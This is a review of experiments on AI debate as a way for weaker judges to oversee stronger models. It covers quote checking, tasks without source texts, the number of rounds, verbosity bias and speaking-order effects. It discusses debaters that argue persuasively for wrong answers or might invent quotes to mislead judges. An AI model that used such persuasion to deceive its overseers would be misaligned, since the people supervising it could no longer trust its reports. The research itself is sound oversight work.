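In the quotes-only debate, two opponents still chose the evidence, each trying to win. Its success is therefore evidence against the value of their commentary, but not against the value of having two sides. The result may also depend on how much text the judge saw. If the usual word limits applied, six speeches made only of quotes could show the judge up to 900 words, or roughly a sixth of a typical story. The judge might have done better simply because it read more of the source.

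The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the checking itself. The arguments-only version removed the quotes along with the tags, and no version let debaters use unchecked quotes. The closest evidence comes from a separate test in which Khan and colleagues changed or removed the tags in finished debates on 150 questions. With their early instructions to the judge, accuracy barely changed, so the judge was relying on unverified quotes as much as verified ones. With stricter instructions, accuracy was high when only the wrong side's quotes became unverified and low when only the right side's did.

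A check is useful only if the judge pays attention to it, and the researchers found that model judges sometimes still believed unverified quotes after being told not to. But we can't tell from finished debates how the debaters would have behaved without a check, and they might have invented far more quotes.

All these tests used a model judge that newer systems have surpassed. Neither Kenton and colleagues later in 2024 nor Carro and colleagues in 2026 repeated the comparison. Human judges in the 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues were also more accurate with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments, but the differences were small and those judges could search the story.

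### Is a quote checker realistic?

Kenton and colleagues concluded from the results with quotes alone that quote verification, rather than argument, contributes most to accuracy on QuALITY. They added that such a tool may be unrealistic for the problem debate is supposed to solve. People supervising a system far more capable than themselves may have no text in which to look up the answer.

Their reading is right about the relative value of quotes and arguments in that experiment, but it goes too far in crediting verification, because no version had unchecked quotes for comparison.

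Khan and colleagues had already acknowledged that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, they wrote, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was correct, and the judge would have no way of finding out. They think useful debate will require such evidence, and they expect debaters in other fields to rely on other tools, such as simulators in mathematics and experimental data in physics.

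So the two teams agree that the tool matters but disagree about how often something like it will be available. A similar tool may be harder to provide in other fields than it is for QuALITY. When a question is about a story, the story is the final authority, so a genuine quote is direct evidence about what is in dispute. In a scientific debate, software could confirm that a paper contains a sentence, but the sentence might be false. Khan and colleagues add that a scientific question may require far more evidence than a question about a short story, and that a model may know things from its training that it can't trace to any source.

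### Tasks with nothing to quote

Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on questions that come without a source text, which they call closed tasks. These covered general knowledge, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and very difficult science. Here is how they compare with the reading tasks:

| | Reading tasks | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Only the debaters see it | None |
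| Quote tool | Yes | No |
| Judge's information | Less than the debaters' | Same as the debaters' |
| Debate compared with consultancy | More accurate | More accurate |
| Debate compared with the unaided baseline | More accurate, except with the weakest judge | Depends on the judge |

On the closed tasks, GPT-3.5 judged more accurately with debate than without help (p = 0.037), while the difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 could be chance (p = 0.1). Debate made Gemma 7B (the weakest judge) and Gemini Pro 1.5 (the same model as the debaters) less accurate. On a separate task with images, which the judge could also see, debate made no clear difference compared with no help (p = 0.11).

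Khan and colleagues had found something similar in earlier work. When GPT-4 played both the debaters and the judge, debate did worse on nine of ten benchmarks than simpler ways of using a single model. Replacing the judge with the weaker Claude 2 didn't make debate helpful either.

Debate adds less on closed tasks than on reading tasks, but the missing quote tool may not be the reason, because the judge's information also changes. On a reading task, the debaters know something the judge doesn't, and checked quotes give them a reliable way to pass it on. A closed task has no hidden text to reveal or check quotes against, and the judge may know enough to ignore the debate. Any of these differences could explain the smaller benefit, so the comparison doesn't show that debate needs checked quotes to improve on an unaided judge.

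Two versions of GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, allow a fairer comparison because they use the same questions. In the closed version, debaters work from their own knowledge. In the reading version, they also receive an expert's explanation of the correct answer, which they can quote. Kenton and colleagues included both versions to compare them directly, but the reading version changes what the debaters know as well as adding quote checking. Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters on GPQA often lacked the knowledge to build a persuasive argument, so the explanation could help a lot even if nobody checked the quotes. Isolating the effect of quote checking would take a third version, in which debaters had the explanation but the judge didn't know which quotes were genuine.

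Missing quotes don't seem to have been the main problem on closed tasks, since a quote checker would have helped with few of the mistakes that Kenton and colleagues examined. They looked at 24 debates in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about formal logic, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 came from the task on common misconceptions. The question was ambiguous in six of them, and the judge needed outside information that it couldn't verify in only one.

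The closed tasks also show that debate can beat consultancy without checked quotes. But debate did only about as well as no help at all, so consultancy must have left most judges worse off than answering on their own. Debate's advantage over consultancy on these tasks came largely from protecting judges against a single misleading expert.

Checked quotes don't guarantee debate an advantage either. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the expert in 2023, judges could trust the quotes in both protocols, but debate did no better than consultancy.

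### A recent test without a hidden text

The closed tasks leave out the important case where the judge knows less than the debaters but has no checked quotes. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment with human judges comes close to it. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements on each. The debaters defended opposing statements over three rounds, in speeches of at most 100 words.

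The researchers describe no hidden source text or quote tool. The debaters relied on a more capable model's general knowledge rather than on privileged access to a document. They might still have quoted from memory, but the judge had no tool like the one used on QuALITY to check whether a quote was genuine.

The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). In a separate group that had a consultancy instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

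Comparing the same judges before and after keeps those who already know the answer from adding to the gain, since they are right both times. The consultancy group also answered twice without improving, so a second attempt isn't enough to explain the result.

But the comparison measures the combined effect of everything in the debate. Judges might have learned new facts, followed the rebuttals, or trusted whichever side sounded better informed. Because no group saw checked evidence, the comparison also can't show how much a quote tool would have added. The gap between 57.6% and the 88% that human judges reached in Khan and colleagues' debates doesn't isolate the effect of quotes either, because the questions, judges and debaters also differed.

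Another difficulty is that the debate group began with only 41.3% accuracy on the specific statements, although the researchers aimed for about half of the judges to begin with a correct belief about the general topic. A debate that merely confused judges into guessing would raise their accuracy to 50%, producing more than half of the observed gain. The percentages imply 92 judges in the debate group, so the final 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above guessing.

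The comparison with consultancy is similarly uncertain. The debate group improved and the consultancy group didn't, but their final scores differ by 9 points with a standard error of about 8. The consultancy group also started 10 points higher, so it had less to gain from guessing.

Another group's results provide some support for a real effect. Its members first read a debate alone, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before they discussed it with one another. Guessing can't explain a rise from that starting point. However, the change wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.118). Debate can probably help people even without checked quotes, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

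For model judges, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. Most of these models already knew the answers to most questions, so for them the experiment resembled a closed task more than a hidden-passage task. Gemma, by far the smallest model in the table, did no better than guessing after reading the arguments.

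Carro and colleagues also told the models to hold a particular view of each topic, which was right in half of the cases. This lowered the models' starting accuracy to about 50%, closer to that of the human judges. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4 still didn't improve. High starting scores therefore explain some of the mixed results, but not all. A model told to hold a false view may still be able to identify the right answer, so its accuracy could rise because it stops following the instruction rather than because it learns anything from the debate.

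## Do more rounds make judges more accurate?

In theory, a judge can settle harder questions if the debaters have more chances to answer each other. Experiments since 2022 have mostly found no such gain.

### Why more rounds should help

The 2018 debate proposal by Irving and colleagues includes an argument from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. The argument treats the judge as a program that can do only a limited amount of checking. If the debaters play perfectly, this judge can answer questions that it couldn't answer alone, and the more often the debaters alternate, the harder those questions can be.

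Chess shows why. Imagine a judge who knows the rules and recognises checkmate but can't plan ahead, and who has to decide whether White can force mate in two moves. If only White speaks, White can name a first move, but the judge can't tell whether Black has an escape. If Black then picks a reply and White answers it, the judge only has to look at the final position. A perfect opponent would have picked an escape if there was one, so if White still mates, the claim is true. In symbols, the judge has settled a question of this form:

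there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ with judge(x₁, x₂, x₃) = accept

An adviser who makes a single statement can help this judge only with problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once someone supplies them. Each further alternation between speakers adds a "for every" or a "there is" to the questions the judge can decide, which moves the judge up one level in a hierarchy of problem classes. If the number of statements can grow with the size of the problem, the judge reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that each level of the hierarchy contains harder problems than the one below.

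This argument doesn't imply that extra rounds help with every question. If one line of a story proves an answer, the judge needs only that line. The argument also assumes perfect play. Kenton and colleagues note that the theory guarantees accurate verdicts only for debaters that have finished training on the judge's decisions, and that their own debaters had no such training.

### What each round adds

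A simultaneous debate that stops after one round contains no replies, so the judge reads two independent cases for opposing answers, as in double consultancy. Neither protocol lets the experts see each other's arguments, but the two can still differ in how the researchers instruct or train the experts.

In the second round, each debater can criticise the other's opening, and in the third, each can answer that criticism. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds because they thought this was the minimum for a reasonable exchange. Three rounds also gave human judges two chances to speak in interactive debates and kept them from ending debates too early, as Michael and colleagues had seen some judges do in 2023.

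A simultaneous debate of N rounds has N − 1 rounds of possible replies, and neither side can answer a claim that first appears in the last round. Comparing one-round debates with three-round debates tests whether replies help at all. Comparing three-round debates with six-round debates tests whether a longer exchange helps once each side has had a chance to attack and defend.

### Tests with more and fewer rounds

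Khan and colleagues ran the widest test in early 2024. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated 400 QuALITY questions for up to six rounds, always using the most persuasive of sixteen drafts. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate but didn't improve with more rounds, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after two. The model judges did best after one or two rounds, so the three rounds in the main experiments may have slightly lowered debate's score.

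Later that year, Kenton and colleagues compared three rounds with one, on tasks with and without a hidden text, and found no significant difference in judge accuracy for either debate or consultancy. They call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, but add that trained debaters might make better use of the extra rounds.

| Study | Comparison | Result for debate |
|---|---|---|
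| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Up to 6 rounds on QuALITY | No gain; GPT-3.5-Turbo gets worse after 2 |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | 1 round or 3, on several kinds of task | No significant difference |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024 | 1 round or 2 on QuALITY, with trained debaters | Equally accurate |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Opening positions with or without rebuttals, on code and logic puzzles | No measurable difference |

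Elasky and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with much stronger models and harder tasks. In two of their five pairings, Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro. Almost all of the benefit came from the opening position of the second debater, the critic, and removing the later speeches made no measurable difference. They therefore suggest a shorter procedure in which one model answers, another criticises the answer, and the judge decides.

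But even without rebuttals, the judge in this procedure sees one side respond to the other, because the critic reads the proposed solution before taking a position. In a one-round QuALITY debate, neither side responds to the other. The 2026 result therefore suggests that one criticism is enough on these tasks, but it doesn't suggest that judges can do without criticism.

All these tests could also have missed small effects. At 75% accuracy, a score from 400 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions per task, or 384 across their three reading tasks, so the difference between one and three rounds would have a standard error of about 3 points if the samples were independent. Asking the same questions in both conditions should reduce this error, but a gain of 2 or 3 points could still be hard to detect.

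There is less evidence about human judges. Adding rebuttals didn't help the judges in Parrish and colleagues' 2022 experiment, but those judges could search the story themselves. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. The researchers didn't test this, because all their experiments with human judges used three rounds.

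### Why extra speeches may not help

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the first speeches are often enough to settle a QuALITY question. If so, experiments on this dataset can't show much benefit from pointing out flaws in an opponent's case, which is a large part of debate's purpose. This would reconcile the experiments with the theory.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, print a debate that illustrates the point. The puzzle is to combine 3, 3, 7 and 7 into 24, using each number once, and the debaters disagree about which intermediate result is correct. The debater defending 3/7 gives a full solution in its opening speech:

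(3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24

The first debater's opponent defends 6 and never finds a solution that uses it. In later rounds, the opponent proposes 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. The first debater correctly points this out, but the judge could have checked the answer after the first speech. The same judge model also chose correctly in double consultancy, where neither expert could point out the other's mistake.

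Khan and colleagues explain their results differently, suggesting that debaters defending wrong answers become more persuasive to model judges as the rounds go on, partly because their opponents choose poor quotes. They expect that accuracy would not fall if debaters were better at finding quotes.

However, they also had GPT-4-Turbo rate the draft speeches, and it found the wrong side less convincing in later rounds and the right side more convincing. These ratings apply to individual speeches, while the verdict depends on the whole transcript, so increasingly persuasive lies could still explain the lack of improvement. But the ratings weaken that explanation, at least when GPT-4-Turbo is the judge.

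The explanation may be simpler for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Khan and colleagues think weaker judges can't weigh the arguments properly as the debate gets longer. If so, the right number of rounds depends on how strong the judge is.

### More rounds can help consultancy

In Khan and colleagues' six-round test, judge accuracy improved with more rounds in consultancy but not in debate. Khan and colleagues think the judge becomes less inclined to agree with the consultant as a model asks more questions. The judge did become harder to persuade, whether the consultant was right or wrong.

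Accuracy can rise even when both correct and incorrect consultants become less persuasive. Suppose half the consultants are correct, and a judge at first believes 90% of the correct ones and 80% of the incorrect ones, then later believes 85% and 65%. Accuracy rises from 55% to 60%, because the judge's added suspicion leads them to reject more incorrect consultants than correct ones.

In this experiment, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank with more rounds, because debate stayed level or got worse while consultancy improved. A study with one round would have reported a larger benefit from debate than a study with six, even with the same models and questions.

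We can't attribute the whole change to the extra speeches, though, because each new round of consultancy also brought another question for the consultant, while nobody questioned the debaters. Kenton and colleagues didn't find a significant change in consultancy when they went from one round to three, so the improvement may depend on the models or require more than three rounds.

### Rounds, words and evidence

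A longer debate usually gives the judge more to read as well as more replies. Khan and colleagues' word limits allowed 900 words over three rounds in both debate and consultancy. Researchers who change the number of rounds have to decide whether to keep the limit per speech or the limit for the whole debate:

| Rounds | Total if each speech has 150 words | Length of each speech if the total is 900 words |
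|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 words | 450 words |
| 3 | 900 words | 150 words |
| 6 | 1,800 words | 75 words |

If an experiment adds rounds but keeps the same length limit for each speech, the debate gets longer, so the effect of more replies can't be separated from the effect of more text. Keeping the total length fixed avoids this but leaves less room to develop each argument. Khan and colleagues don't mention a fixed total when they describe their six-round test. If they kept the limit per speech, the judge didn't become more accurate even with twice as much text and twice as many chances for debaters to quote the story.

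More words don't necessarily mean more evidence either. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 98% of the material that the fully trained consultant quoted in its second speech had already been quoted in its first, so the second speech showed the judge almost nothing new from the story.

Length also matters because many model judges have a verbosity bias, a tendency to favour longer arguments even when they are worse. Khan and colleagues noticed the problem when they asked debaters to revise their speeches in response to criticism. The revised speeches won more often, but they were also longer, so the team couldn't tell whether the arguments were better.

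To measure the bias, the team ran a tournament on 291 questions in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo wrote speeches of about 100, 200 or 300 words. Longer speeches earned higher ratings from the GPT-4-Turbo judge. For the later experiments, they asked debaters for 100 words and rejected speeches that were too far from that length.

A judge with this bias may not become less accurate when both debaters write more, because the extra length helps both sides. The bias is more likely to reduce accuracy when one side writes more. A consultant has no opponent to match its length, so longer speeches could make a judge more likely to accept its answer whether or not it is right. The consultants in the six-round test became less persuasive as the rounds went on, so any benefit from writing more was too small to outweigh the judge's growing suspicion.

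Unlike Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues told both debaters and consultants to write at most 150 words per turn. A three-round debate could therefore contain 900 words of argument, compared with 450 from a consultant, and this extra text may confound their finding that debate beats consultancy. However, they found no significant loss of accuracy when they shortened debates to one round, which contains at most 300 words. If these shorter debates still beat three-round consultancy, they did so with less text, so length is unlikely to explain the advantage.

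### What the pilot experiments say about length

Khan and colleagues' pilot experiments with human judges provide more evidence about length. Between November 2023 and the main experiment in December, the researchers kept changing the models, instructions and word limits. These are the experiments that included static debates:

| Start | Questions | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November | 32 | First test, with GPT-4 and no selection among drafts |
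| 15 November | 16 | GPT-4-Turbo, with the best of four drafts |
| 16 November | 16 | Instructions that encourage more conflict |
| 24 November | 16 | Debaters revise their speeches after criticism |
| 30 November | 32 | Speeches of either 80–110 or 300–350 words |
| 7 December | 16 | At most 150 words for debaters and 300 for consultants |
| 20 December | 47 | Main experiment, with the best of sixteen drafts |

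Accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% throughout. The experiment of 30 November is the most useful for separating the effect of length from the effect of rounds, because its short debates (480 to 660 words) and long debates (1,800 to 2,100 words) all had three rounds. Roughly tripling the text therefore changed accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, although 56% of the judges in the earlier survey had said that longer arguments were easier to judge.

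Comparisons between the other experiments are weaker because each one used new questions. The team couldn't reuse questions that judges had already seen. If a new batch is easier or harder than the last, the difference in difficulty can hide the harm or benefit of a change.

Each batch had only 16 questions, so chance differences between batches could matter a lot. If judges' accuracy on individual questions typically varies by 15 points around the average, the averages for two batches would differ by about 5 points through luck alone, which is nearly the whole range from 86% to 92%. The researchers also often changed several things at once, so two changes with opposite effects could have cancelled out.

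Human judges may also have had little room to improve, since their accuracy with debate was already close to the estimated full-text ceiling. The model judge was well below its own ceiling and extra rounds didn't close the gap, so a lack of room to improve can't explain the result for models.

### Opposing experts without replies

Double consultancy tests the value of replies more directly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* introduced this comparison in 2024, along with ensembled consultancy, in which the judge considers each side separately and then averages its two answers. The experts were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo judged them on QuALITY:

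| What the judge had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, right half the time | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, judged together (double consultancy) | 75% |
| A two-round debate | 77% |

An invented example, in which the correct answer is A, shows how averaging helps. The judge gives A an 80% chance after hearing only the consultant for A, and a 40% chance after hearing only the consultant for B. The first verdict is right and the second is wrong, but the average is 60% for A, so the combined verdict is right. Averaging works here because the judge tends to believe whichever consultant it hears, but believes the one with the better case more strongly.

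Showing both cases together added another 3 points, presumably because the judge could compare them directly. Double consultancy thus closed 7 points of the 9-point gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, even though the consultants never replied to each other. The remaining 2 points may not come from replies either. The researchers trained the debaters to win debates but trained all the consultants to win ordinary consultancies, so the debaters may have learned to write more useful speeches.

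One of the printed debates suggests why the replies added so little. The debaters disagree about whether a family travelling through space are missionaries or want to make money. In the second round, each accuses the other, in almost identical terms, of misinterpreting a character's words. A judge who can't read the story has little way of knowing which accusation is fair.

The researchers leave open whether the debaters failed to refute each other or the judge failed to use good refutations. The debaters could have failed because they were small models, in which case stronger debaters might gain more from a second round.

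The 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues used stronger experts and exam questions at or beyond graduate level, with no hidden text. They selected 620 cases in which two different models disagreed and one of them was right. GPT-4o debated Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 debated Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

Average accuracy was 57.0% with double consultancy and 49.2% with debate, which is about the same as guessing at random between the two answers. Double consultancy beat debate in 8 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and dataset, although Jiang and colleagues write that protocols with interaction, such as debate, generally beat double consultancy. The gap was largest on the hardest dataset, where debate scored between 33% and 44% and double consultancy between 51% and 58%.

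Replies may have hurt these weak judges, much as extra rounds hurt GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2024. Jiang and colleagues suggest that several rounds of interaction may be too demanding to follow on very difficult questions. But the experts in double consultancy also wrote five speeches each, so the number of speeches can't explain the difference. The instructions differed too. Debaters had a limit of 150 words per speech, while Jiang and colleagues mention no such limit for double consultancy. In the printed example, the consultants also had a specific task in each round, such as strengthening a weak point or giving a simpler explanation, which may have made their speeches more useful.

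Disagreement resolution, the protocol Jiang and colleagues propose, did best on average, at 62.1%. The experts look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and after each turn they can keep their answer or switch. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini almost always accepted an agreed answer. The result therefore depends mostly on whether the experts convince each other of the correct answer, rather than on whether more rounds help a judge choose between them.

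The judge's strength also matters. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 points for the stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues used the same five-turn maximum throughout, so their results don't show whether the weakest judges would have done better with a shorter debate.

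## Does it matter whether debaters write at the same time or one after the other?

In a sequential debate, the second speaker can answer everything the first one says, but nobody can answer the second speaker's closing speech. An experiment from 2025 found that second speakers win more often. This advantage doesn't necessarily make the judge less accurate, and a comparison from 2024 found no significant difference in accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates.

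### A two-round debate under each format

Suppose a diamond necklace disappears during a party. Alice argues that Fiona took it, because Fiona wore pointed heels and there are heel marks in the carpet. Bob argues that the Colonel took it, because the Colonel's baggy suit has pockets large enough to hide it. The case is one of four detective stories used in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), an experiment discussed below. In this example, each debater gives two speeches, and Alice's speech comes first in the transcript in each round.

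| Speech | What the writer has seen under simultaneous turns | What the writer has seen under sequential turns |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's first | Nothing | Nothing |
| Bob's first | Nothing | Alice's first |
| Alice's second | Both first speeches | Both first speeches |
| Bob's second | Both first speeches | Both first speeches and Alice's second |

Under simultaneous turns, each debater can answer one speech, the opponent's opening. Under sequential turns, Alice can still answer only one, but Bob can answer two. In a debate of N rounds, the numbers are:

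simultaneous: N − 1 speeches for each debater

sequential: N − 1 speeches for the first debater and N for the second

Bob's extra reply should matter most in short debates. In a single round, he can answer Alice but she can't answer him. In three rounds, he can answer three of her speeches and she can answer two of his.

The formats also differ in how many closing speeches go unanswered. Suppose Alice claims in her second and final speech that no other guest wore pointed heels. Under sequential turns, Bob can reply that the marks may be left over from an earlier party, and Alice can't respond. Under simultaneous turns, neither debater sees the other's final speech before writing their own, so both speeches go unanswered and neither side has the last word. A judge who doesn't know the debaters wrote at the same time might think Bob avoided Alice's newest point.

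Sequential turns are a source of unfairness, but they also allow criticism sooner. In Elasky and colleagues' 2026 experiments, most of debate's benefit came from the critic's opening, which criticized what the other debater had just written. If the two had written at the same time, that criticism would have needed another round.

### Three effects of going second

Going second combines three effects that are easy to confuse. Bob, who goes second, sees Alice's speech before he writes his own, so he can target her weakest claim. He also speaks last, so she can't correct him. The judge reads his speech after hers, which could matter even if neither debater had seen the other's work, because some judges may give more weight to what they read first and others to what they read last.

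When debaters write at the same time, only the order in which the judge reads their speeches favours one side. Experimenters can balance this by showing the judge the same speeches in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did with their model judges.

Swapping the order in which the judge reads the speeches doesn't work for a sequential debate. If Bob's speech answers Alice's, a judge who reads his first sees a reply to a speech they haven't read. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, give this as their reason for swapping the order only in simultaneous debates.

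For sequential debates, experimenters can instead run a second debate in which the other debater goes first. Both debaters then benefit equally from going second. If a model wins 60% of its debates when it goes second and 45% when it goes first, going second raises its win rate by 15 percentage points. But experimenters can't tell how much of that increase comes from seeing the opponent's speech, how much from having the last word, and how much from the order in which the judge reads the speeches.

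Other rules can weaken the advantage of speaking last without changing the other effects of turn order. Liu and colleagues barred new evidence from the final rebuttals, which limits how much the last speaker can gain from going unanswered. In Michael and colleagues' 2023 experiment, the debaters took turns after their openings, but neither could count on having the last word because the judge decided when to stop.

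### Average accuracy can hide an advantage

Kenton and colleagues directly compared simultaneous and sequential turns in 2024. They noted that Bob, who speaks second in sequential turns, might gain from having the last word. Alice's speech came first in the transcript under both formats, so the comparison tests the combined effect of seeing the opponent's speech and having the last word. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy and concluded that the asymmetry is unimportant.

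That conclusion is reasonable for average accuracy, but it doesn't show that Bob has no advantage. The correct answer was equally likely to be Alice's or Bob's. If going second makes Bob more persuasive, the judge becomes more accurate when he is right and less accurate when he is wrong:

accuracy(sequential) = ½ × [accuracy when the second debater is right + accuracy when the first debater is right]

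Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time when debaters write at the same time. When Bob writes second, the same judge is right in 82% of the debates where Bob has the correct answer and 67% of those where Alice has it. The average is 74.5%, so a 15-point advantage for going second lowers accuracy by only half a point. An experiment with 128 questions per task, like this one, would have almost no chance of detecting that drop. To find the advantage, researchers have to count how often the second debater wins.

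The advantage still matters to someone who relies on a single debate. In this example, the chance of a correct verdict depends heavily on which debater went second, even though the average barely changes.

Kenton and colleagues found that their judges often had a position bias, more so in debate than in the other protocols. They numbered the two answers 1 and 2 and averaged the numbers each judge chose. Each number was correct equally often, so an unbiased judge should average about 1.5.

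The team also had every question judged twice, with the answers swapped the second time. This had little effect on accuracy, did not change the judges' average choice, and made the results only slightly less variable. The team concluded that randomising which answer comes first is enough, without a second verdict.

Khan and colleagues also swapped the order, but they showed the judge the same speeches again, so if the verdict consistently changed, presentation was the cause. Kenton and colleagues generated a new debate for the reversed order, so the verdict could also change because the debaters wrote something different. Alice also always defended answer 1 and always came first in the transcript, so a judge who leaned towards answer 1 may have preferred either the first speech or the first option on the list.

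### The second speaker's advantage in 2025

The evidence for a second-speaker advantage comes from Carro and colleagues' 2025 study, which tested whether models argue better for positions they already hold. It used 145 moral dilemmas and opinion questions, such as whether a doctor should perform a life-saving operation that the patient's insurance won't cover if the doctor would have to pay for the supplies.

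GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated each other in all six pairings, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates. Each debater wrote three speeches of about 200 words. Every pairing had 290 sequential debates, and each model opened half of them.

If order didn't matter, the second speaker would win about 145 of the 290 debates. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than that. The main text describes these results as highly significant but doesn't give the percentages. With 290 debates, a win rate of about 56% is significant at the 5% level, and 60% gives a p-value below 0.001. So the advantage could be moderate even though the evidence against an even split is strong.

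The exception was GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-o3 won 76% of these debates, so there may have been less room for order to change the result.

The advantage of going second hardly affected how the models ranked overall. The models took turns opening the sequential debates, so each had this advantage equally often. The researchers gave each model an Elo rating, a score that predicts how often one player beats another. GPT-o3 scored 110.7 in simultaneous debates and 107.6 in sequential ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.9 and 6.0. In both formats, these ratings imply that GPT-o3 would beat Claude Sonnet 4 about 64% of the time.

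However, order may not explain all the extra wins, because the first speaker also chose which side to defend. Before choosing, it read a description of a judge whose values conflicted with its own beliefs. In one example, a model that believed in doing one's duty read about a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. Models often switched to the side the described judge would prefer.

But the real judge never received this description and was instructed to be objective. The first speaker was therefore often appealing to a judge other than the one deciding the debate, and the second speaker got the side that the first speaker believed in. That side may have been easier to defend, because the study found that models were more persuasive when they argued for their own beliefs, and the second speaker may have shared the first one's view. The judge also strongly favored particular sides,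 choosing the same one in about 86% of the sequential debates on a given question.

If Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to agree with the debaters' original beliefs, the second speaker would win more than half of the debates even if order had no effect. The study's simultaneous debates avoided this problem because each model defended both sides of every question. A sequential experiment could do the same, or assign the sides at random.

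The study's questions have no agreed right answers, so it also can't show whether going second makes verdicts less accurate, and it couldn't repeat the 2024 accuracy comparison with newer models.

### A first-speaker advantage that may come from the stories

The 2026 study by Liu and colleagues at Brown University appears to show the opposite advantage with human judges. Each of 369 participants read one debate between two AIs about a detective story and chose which of two suspects was guilty, with a small bonus for the right answer. The debaters took turns describing the scene, accusing a suspect and rebutting each other. Participants had to open the six speeches in order.

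Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second (p < 0.001). In most of the debates, the researchers had added a rhetorical trick to one side. In the debates without one, judges were right 75% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 32% when it spoke second.

But the experiment used only four stories, and in each of them the same side always spoke first:

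| Story | Side that spoke first | Human judges who were right | Model judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | The one accusing the culprit | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | The one accusing the culprit | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | The one accusing an innocent suspect | 29% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | The one accusing an innocent suspect | 51% | 5 of 6 |

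The human figures cover the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The model judges read the versions without rhetorical tricks.

Any comparison between the two speaking orders is also a comparison between the top two stories and the bottom two. Speaking order is therefore confounded with story:

observed gap = effect of speaking order + difference in difficulty between the two pairs of stories

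The gap across all the debates is about 22 points. If the two pairs of stories are equally difficult, speaking order accounts for the whole gap. If the top pair is 22 points easier, speaking order has no effect. If the top pair is harder, speaking first helps by more than 22 points. The human results fit all three possibilities, because nobody read the same story in the other order.

Judges may have found the culprit more often in the top two stories because those stories contained better clues. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 judges whose explanations relied on physical evidence, such as the heel marks, were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. The explanations for the bottom two stories mentioned physical evidence only three times.

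The model judges showed the opposite pattern, with 5 of 12 verdicts correct on the top pair and 8 of 12 on the bottom pair, so the bottom pair isn't harder for every kind of judge. But this doesn't settle how difficult the stories were for people, who may respond to different clues. The models may also have had a position bias of their own, since they chose the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts.

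Liu and colleagues balanced the speaking order by having the side accusing the culprit speak first in two stories and second in the other two. This prevents a preference for the first speaker from raising average accuracy. They write that the balancing let them estimate the effect of speaking order without confounding, but that requires running the same story in both orders.

The small p-value is misleading for the same reason. Its calculation assumes that the 369 judges provide independent evidence about speaking order, but there were only four stories. If order had no effect and the researchers had randomly chosen the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first, they would have picked the two with the highest accuracy one time in six, since four stories make six possible pairs. Even a much larger gap between the pairs would not change that probability. Likewise, the comparison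 between 75% and 32% involves 72 people but only four transcripts.

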